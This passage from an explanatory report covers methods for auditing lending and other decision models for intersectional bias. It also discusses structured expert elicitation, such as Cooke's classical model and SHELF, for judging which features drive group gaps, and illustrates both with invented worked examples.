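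The screen also missed an important interaction because the groups were too small. With 31 castes and six classes, a typical caste and class combination contained only about 54 people. The screen flagged poor working-class Dalits in none of the models using trait scores and in two using individual answers. The researchers then ran a more direct test, changing only caste and class in otherwise identical descriptions. For comparison, they made a small change in age and class, which they did not expect to interact. In 12 of the 13 models, caste and class interacted more strongly than age and class did.

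Auditors can run such a test only if they can put invented cases through the system. A file of past decisions is not enough, and small groups are the biggest problem when that file is all an auditor has.

### Searching for the group with the largest gap

An auditor may care more about which group does worst than about interactions. Methods for finding such groups go back to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a 2018 paper by Michael Kearns and colleagues. Its algorithms search for the groups whose results differ most from everyone else's. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025), Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues point out that the 2018 algorithms mainly deal with groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes. Such a group is hard to describe. It might contain, for example, everyone whose points for age, sex and ethnicity add up to more than some total.

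Němeček and colleagues consider only groups that share particular values, such as Black women. They look for the group S with the largest value of

| share of approved applicants who are in S − share of rejected applicants who are in S |

In the loan example with 100 applicants in each group, the lender approves 230 people and rejects 170. Older women make up 19.6% of those approved (45 people) and 32.4% of those rejected (55 people), a difference of 12.8 points. For women as a whole, the shares are 43.5% and 58.8%, a difference of 15.3 points. The search would therefore return women as a whole (or men, who have the same difference), even though older women have the lowest approval rate. The measure favours large groups, so an auditor worried about a small one should also compare approval rates.

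The search can find a pair even when each attribute looks fair by itself. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with free software and invented data in which every race and every age group does equally well. The software identifies the youngest members of one race as the most disadvantaged group.

A computer search can also handle combinations of far more than two features. One set of census data in the tests by Němeček and colleagues had 14 attributes, which define over five billion groups. Their program treats the search as an optimisation problem, so a solver can rule out many groups at once instead of checking each one. It nearly always found the best answer within ten minutes.

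Němeček and colleagues also prove that the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, however, their formula still requires about 142,000 approved and 142,000 rejected applicants to be 95% sure that the true maximum is no more than 5 points above the estimate. In their experiments, the estimates became stable with far fewer records, but most lenders would have to rely on these experimental results instead of the proof.

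### Pairs with an ordinary feature

Other methods can find pairs that include an ordinary feature. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, use a simpler model to imitate the one they want to audit:

y = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum adds a separate effect for each feature, and the second adds a joint effect for each pair. Including every pair would require more data than most auditors have, so the researchers rank all pairs by interaction strength and keep only the highest. An auditor can then look for protected attributes among the remaining pairs. But a high rank does not show that a pair matters for fairness, since the strongest interaction in a loan model might be between income and loan size.

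Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for groups in which one feature has an unusual influence on predictions. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which teachers steer bright students in the majority group towards finance and those in a minority group towards mathematics. A model that selects finance students will find most bright students overall but miss those in the minority. Chang and colleagues' method would detect this because studying finance predicts ability only in the majority group.

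Chang and colleagues define the feature importance disparity as the difference between a feature's average attribution score in a group and its average among everyone. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of prior offences mattered much more for a group made up largely of Native American and African American men. The model was only about 1% less accurate for this group, so an auditor comparing accuracy might have overlooked the group. Yet training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. They suggest investigating whether the police treated these men differently, which could make the record of their offences misleading.

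The method finds different groups from a search for gaps in false positive rates. Chang and colleagues used Kearns's software to find the groups with the largest gaps, and these had much smaller feature importance disparities than the groups their own search found. Some groups with large feature importance disparities had lower false positive rates than everyone else.

The size of a disparity can be misleading too. In one dataset, age was 225 times as important for one group as for the whole population, but its average score in the population was almost zero, which inflates any ratio. The search results are also unstable because the attribution scores they are based on are unstable.

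An auditor can also look for individual cases of discrimination. Existing test programs create pairs of imaginary people who differ only in a protected attribute, then check whether the model treats them differently. These programs mostly change the other features at random from one pair to the next. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, guide the search by choosing one unprotected feature to pair with the protected attribute.

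To choose a feature to pair with the protected attribute, the method first estimates from the training data which features affect which others. It then picks the feature with the highest causal score among the ordinary features that the protected attribute affects directly and that lie on a path to the outcome. The test program starts with examples that vary on both the protected attribute and the chosen feature, then keeps both fixed while changing the others. It counts a case as discrimination only if two people differ in the protected attribute alone.

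Du and Chen tried this with six test programs, four types of model and eight datasets. Their method improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) across three measures of unfairness. In one test for sex discrimination, the share of generated cases that revealed discrimination rose from 30.2% to 34.4%.

They also compared their causal method of selecting a feature with one based on correlation. The causal method did better in 831 of the 1,296 comparisons, or 64%. This understates the difference, because both methods selected the same feature in a third of the comparisons and so had identical results. When the selections differed, the causal method did better in 831 of 864 comparisons. For discrimination by sex in the American income data, the causal method selected "relationship", while the correlation method selected the type of employer.

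Du and Chen's score multiplies the strength of the link between a feature and the protected attribute by the difference between their separate effects on the outcome. This does not measure an interaction, although Du and Chen describe the chosen feature as one that interacts with the protected attribute. A feature with no link to sex would score zero, even if the model used it differently for men and women. The method is therefore better at finding proxies than interactions.

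### What these searches leave out

A screen for interactions does not detect disadvantages that add up without interacting. The Additive Intersectional Screen would not flag older women at Lender A, despite the 40-point gap between them and younger men. Rahul and colleagues warn that an unflagged group may still suffer harm. An auditor should therefore list the largest overall gaps alongside the interactions.

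Correlated features are as hard to separate here as in policy capturing. Rahul and colleagues largely avoided the problem by inventing people whose attributes were nearly independent, but an auditor with only a lender's file cannot do this. If almost every woman in the file has moved recently, there are too few long-settled women to test the pair of sex and time at address.

The choice of features in the regression also affects the result. In the loan example, the flag for older women could disappear if the auditor adds years at address, because these women had moved most recently. That would explain the interaction, but it might also hide a disparity the lender ought to justify.

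Leaving a feature out of the regression can create false flags. Each description in the language model study placed the person in one of 50 scenes, such as a ferry landing. When the regression ignored the scene, the chance of a false flag rose to as much as 23.5% in one model. A loan file might lack a feature with a similar effect, and the auditor could not correct for it. If the file lacks a protected attribute, the auditor cannot directly test any pair that contains it.

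### Where expert judgement returns

Someone still has to choose which features enter the screen and how to divide them into groups. Rahul and colleagues call their list of castes simplified, and Němeček and colleagues divided continuous features into ten bands and merged some categories. An expert can also recognise a flag that makes no sense. In the language model study, the screen flagged "man" with "lesbian" in 11 of 13 models on the individual answers. The researchers had combined attributes independently, so some descriptions were contradictory, and the models may have been reacting to the contradiction.

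The auditor also has to choose a scale. In the language model study, the screen flagged 3.0% of combinations on the trait scores but 7.5% on the individual answers. Lender A has no interaction in percentage points, but an auditor who compares ratios would find one. Being older and being a woman each multiply younger men's 80% by three quarters, which predicts 45% for older women, but the true figure is 40%. The auditor cannot tell from the data which scale is right, and so should choose one before seeing the results.

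The threshold for flagging a pair depends on how the auditor will use the flag. A rule that tolerates some false flags makes sense if each one wastes an afternoon of an analyst's time. But if the auditor intends to accuse a lender of discrimination based on a flag, avoiding even one false flag is worth missing some real interactions.

A strict threshold can miss large differences in small groups. An approval rate near 50%, measured on 50 people, has a standard error of 7 points. With 738 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a difference of about four standard errors, so the approval rate in a group of 50 would have to differ from the prediction by about 28 points to be flagged, assuming the prediction is exact. A 10-point difference would reach the threshold only in a group of about 400 or more.

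Expert judgement can reduce this loss of sensitivity. Suppose an expert names ten combinations before seeing the data. If the auditor tested only those ten, a difference of 20 points would be enough to flag a group of 50. The auditor could also test all 738 and split the 5% risk of a false flag equally between the expert's ten and the other 728. The threshold would then be about 21 points for the expert's combinations and 29 for the rest. Even if the expert chose badly, the threshold for the rest would be only about one point higher than it would be without the expert's list.

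## Can structured questioning improve expert judgement about features?

Naming ten combinations in advance helps an auditor only if the expert chooses them well. The auditor can't easily judge this from an ordinary interview, because nobody records how sure the expert is or checks how well the expert answers similar questions. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning experts, recording their uncertainty and combining their answers. Scientists and engineers use it for quantities they can't measure directly, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. An auditor could use it to estimate the effects of unmeasured features.

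### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which tests experts and gives more weight to those who do well. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works. An analyst asks each expert for three estimates of every quantity, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. Some of the quantities are test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers.

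The three estimates create four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into these intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this:

calibration = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) )

N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in interval k, and pₖ is the expected share. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large the right-hand side tends to be by chance. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

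An expert could get a good calibration score by giving estimates so far apart that they are useless. The model therefore also scores information:

information = average over all questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that interval k covers. The plausible range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' estimates and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. If an expert's estimates are evenly spaced around the middle of this range, the score is 0.37 when they span half of it, 0.95 when they span a quarter and 1.76 when they span a tenth.

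Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that makes the combined answers score best on the test questions.

To combine the answers, analysts average the probabilities that experts assign, not the estimates themselves. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) explain why in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert puts a quantity between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, averaging their estimates gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely.

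### An example with three lending experts

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know how much a lender's approval rate changes when one feature moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile and the others stay the same. The auditor has measured this for ten features by altering test applications. The lender will run only enough further applications to measure one more, and there are three candidates.

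Three experts estimate the change for all 13 features without seeing the measurements. The ten measured features serve as test questions, and the auditor uses a calibration cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 45% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 55% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | none |

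Expert C gives the most precise answers, but six of the ten true values fall outside C's ranges. Expert B has a lower calibration score than Expert A but gets more weight because B's ranges are narrower.

The counts come from examples by Hanea and Nane, who warn against reading much into the difference between 0.83 and 0.39. (They put the third score nearer 0.01, but their formula gives 0.002.) But the weights depend on such differences. If two of B's true answers had fallen just above rather than just below the middle estimate, B would have matched A's calibration and received 72% of the weight.

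The auditor now uses the weights to estimate the chance that each remaining feature changes the approval rate by more than 10 percentage points. The table gives each expert's three estimates in points.

| Feature | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Chance with equal weights | Chance with performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 2, 10, 32 | 10, 16, 25 | 4, 7, 10 | 50% | 75% |
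| Recent credit applications | 1, 10, 30 | 4, 10, 18 | 10, 13, 16 | 65% | 50% |
| Monthly phone bill | 1, 4, 10 | 1, 3, 10 | 10, 12, 16 | 35% | 5% |

For time in current job, A estimates a 50% chance of a change above 10 points, B a 95% chance and C a 5% chance. The performance-weighted probability is 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 95%, or about 75%. The auditor would therefore measure time in current job next, but would have chosen recent credit applications under equal weights.

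These estimates concern approvals in general, so the auditor still has to convert them into contributions to the gap between men and women. Suppose the approval rate changes by 16 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles of time in current job, and men's average time in their current job exceeds women's by half the distance between those percentiles. If the relationship is linear, the feature contributes about 8 points to the gap.

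The auditor could instead ask experts directly about contributions to the gap. The test questions should then also be about the gap, since Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone who does well on one type of question will do well on another.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

An early comparison found that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison scored the weights on the same questions used to set them. An auditor needs to know whether the weights also work on other questions.

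Robert Clemen tested this by leaving out one question at a time, using the rest to set the weights, and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers used the same approach and reached conflicting results.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight towards whoever answered the missing question badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side, so the experts do equally well. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight from the remaining tosses, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail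 only a 32% chance.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, calibration was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke also helped design the score used to compare the two methods. It multiplies calibration by information, and the same product sets the performance weights. An auditor who wants to rank features may care more about an earlier analysis that Colson and Cooke describe. In 74% of its held-out predictions, performance weights gave a middle estimate closer to the truth than equal weights did.

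Experts seem to differ in skill. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were just luck, Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the experts in each study. The real panel's average calibration beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, whereas luck alone should have produced this result in only two or three.

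A short test measures skill imprecisely. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions when time allows. In a study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, leaving out three could change an expert's weight from full to none. A few people can also decide the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight.

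The scores also assume that the test questions are independent, which is unlikely when they are all about features from one lender. If the lender relaxed its rules that year, income, savings and debt might all matter less than the experts expected, and one surprise would count against them three times.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that a test that should fail only 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten test features in the lending example provided only as much information as five independent ones, C's calibration would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, enough to pass the cut-off.

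### Reaching a judgement as a group

An auditor who has not measured any features has no test questions, and needs another way to combine experts' views. One option is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which brings the experts together for a structured meeting. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

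1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice problem.
2. The experts declare any interests and describe their expertise and evidence.
3. Each expert gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for each quantity.
4. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.
5. The experts discuss their differences and agree on a curve that a rational, impartial observer might choose after hearing them.
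6. The facilitator explains what the curve implies, and the experts revise it if necessary.

This suits audits in which people know different things. A loan officer might know that many of the older customers came through an employers' scheme, which would explain to a data scientist why age predicts repayment.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously and do not have to meet. A facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior caseworker to disagree with a manager. But *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which used Cooke's model, criticises Delphi for removing uncertainty by forcing agreement. Auditors should therefore keep the experts' initial answers.

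Williams and colleagues compared the Sheffield framework with performance weights and equal weights while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield framework did best. The study covered only one elicitation, so it does not show which method an auditor should use.

### Four ways to ask about importance

All these procedures depend on what the auditor asks. An expert who struggles to estimate a change in approval rates could express a view of the features in other ways.

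| Method | What the auditor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 points among the features | A stated weight for each feature | The expert may not have a particular outcome or measure in mind |
| Comparing features two at a time | An order of importance and any contradictions in it | Twenty features require 190 comparisons |
| Judging whole cases, as in policy capturing | Weights fitted to the expert's judgements, and possibly interactions | The weights describe the expert, not the lender's system |
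| Drawing a causal diagram | Possible routes from a protected attribute to the outcome | Arrows alone do not show how strong an effect is |

A causal diagram may be the most useful starting point for explaining a group gap. In the loan example, an expert could draw one arrow from sex to years at address and another from years at address to the score. Postcode would have an arrow to the score but no connection with sex. The auditor would then examine years at address first. Someone who instead divided 100 points among the features according to their effect on the score would put postcode first.

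The wording of a question can affect accuracy too. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe a study in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Breaking a question into simpler parts made answers more consistent with each other, but there was little evidence that it made them more accurate. Wright and colleagues suggest letting experts break down the problem however they prefer.

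### When importance depends on another feature

Sometimes an expert can't give a feature a single weight because its importance depends on another feature. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) found this in interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants discussed which features were relevant, then chose between pairs of patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and expected years of life gained.

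Two participants said that having children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. Some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many.

One weight per feature cannot record the view that a feature's effect should depend on another feature. Suppose someone would give patients with children 10 extra points if they are under 50 and none if they are older. A weight of 10 for having children would be wrong for older patients, 0 would be wrong for younger ones, and 5 would be wrong for both.

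Most participants still liked the idea of weighting features, but they could only say which features counted more, not exactly how much more. Four changed their opinions during the interview. An auditor who asked these people to divide 100 points among the features would probably get precise-looking numbers that left out their conditions and doubts.

The interviews were about what should count in a moral decision, so they don't show whether people know how features affect real outcomes. But they suggest a better way to ask about pairs of features. The auditor can ask for the approval rates of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and calculate the interaction from the answers, rather than asking how important sex and age are.

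Four estimates for each of 190 pairs would be 760 estimates, too many for one expert. The auditor could start by asking whether each feature matters more for some people than for others, then request estimates only for the pairs the expert mentions.

### Whom to ask

People without technical training may suggest features that experts leave out. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise which of 20 features a fairness assessment of a credit model should cover. Each person chose about six, and the amount of credit was the only feature nobody chose. Twenty-one people chose gender, 21 chose being a foreign worker, and 20 chose age, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Ten people changed their priorities after working through different definitions of fairness.

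This shows that lay people produce a wider list, but not that the list is more accurate, because the researchers did not check whether the chosen features contributed to real gaps. Participants often chose a feature because they thought it had nothing to do with repaying a loan, which is a view about whether its use is legitimate. Combining all their choices would also barely narrow the search, since 19 features make 171 of the 190 possible pairs. The auditor would have to rank the features by how many people chose them.

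Experience does not guarantee good judgement either. Wright and colleagues argue that people learn to judge probabilities well when they get regular feedback and pay attention to it. American weather forecasters do both, and they have beaten statistical methods at predicting some kinds of weather. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur. Loan officers get much less feedback than either group.

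The auditor could ask experts to rate their own knowledge, but this may not identify the best group. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked 309 online workers to predict the results of American elections. The majority view was right in 77% of races among workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, and in 80% among those who did best on a political quiz. The difference is small, and individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate. A quiz on general knowledge may also be a poor substitute for test questions about the effects of features.

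### Combining judgement with data

If experts record their estimates before anyone sees the results, each feature that the audit later measures can serve as another test question. Showing the experts how they did also gives them the feedback that most lenders' staff lack.

Auditors can also use expert estimates as a prior, which is a statement of what they believe before seeing the data. If the prior and the measurement error both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is

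(m/s² + d/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the experts' estimate, s is its standard deviation, d is the measured value and e is its standard error. Suppose experts expect a feature to change the approval rate by 12 points, with a standard deviation of 4. A small sample shows a change of 4 points, with a standard error of 7. The combined estimate is 10 points, close to what the experts believed. If a larger sample gives the same result with a standard error of 1, the combined estimate falls to 4.5 points.

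An expert's prior has the most influence on small groups, so overconfidence can do the most damage there. An auditor who uses a prior should also report the result from the data alone. Using experts' estimates for planning is safer. In the clinical trial that Williams and colleagues worked on, such estimates helped determine how many patients to recruit. Adding human judgement to a model does not always help, and in the Fragile Families Challenge it made predictions slightly worse.

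### Language models as experts

Auditors could also ask language models which features matter, and test the answers in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports an experiment that used Cooke's weights to combine answers from several language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, but were not best on every measure. They helped most when the pool included unreliable models, which the test questions exposed. When all the models were strong, majority votes and equal weights were competitive.

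That experiment did not have the models rank features, so it doesn't show whether they can identify what drives a lender's approvals. An auditor could test this by adding a language model to the panel as a fourth expert and scoring it on the same ten test features. The measurements should come from unpublished data, because a model's training data may include results from well-known datasets such as COMPAS. Agreement between several models would be weak evidence, since they may have learned the same common beliefs from similar text.

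None of these studies tested structured elicitation in a fairness audit. Luo and colleagues came closest by having participants choose features for a fairness assessment, but they did not score the choices against measured gaps. An organisation that audits many models could run such a test by asking half of its auditors for an ordinary list of features and having the other half follow a structured procedure, then comparing how much of the measured gap each group's lists account for.
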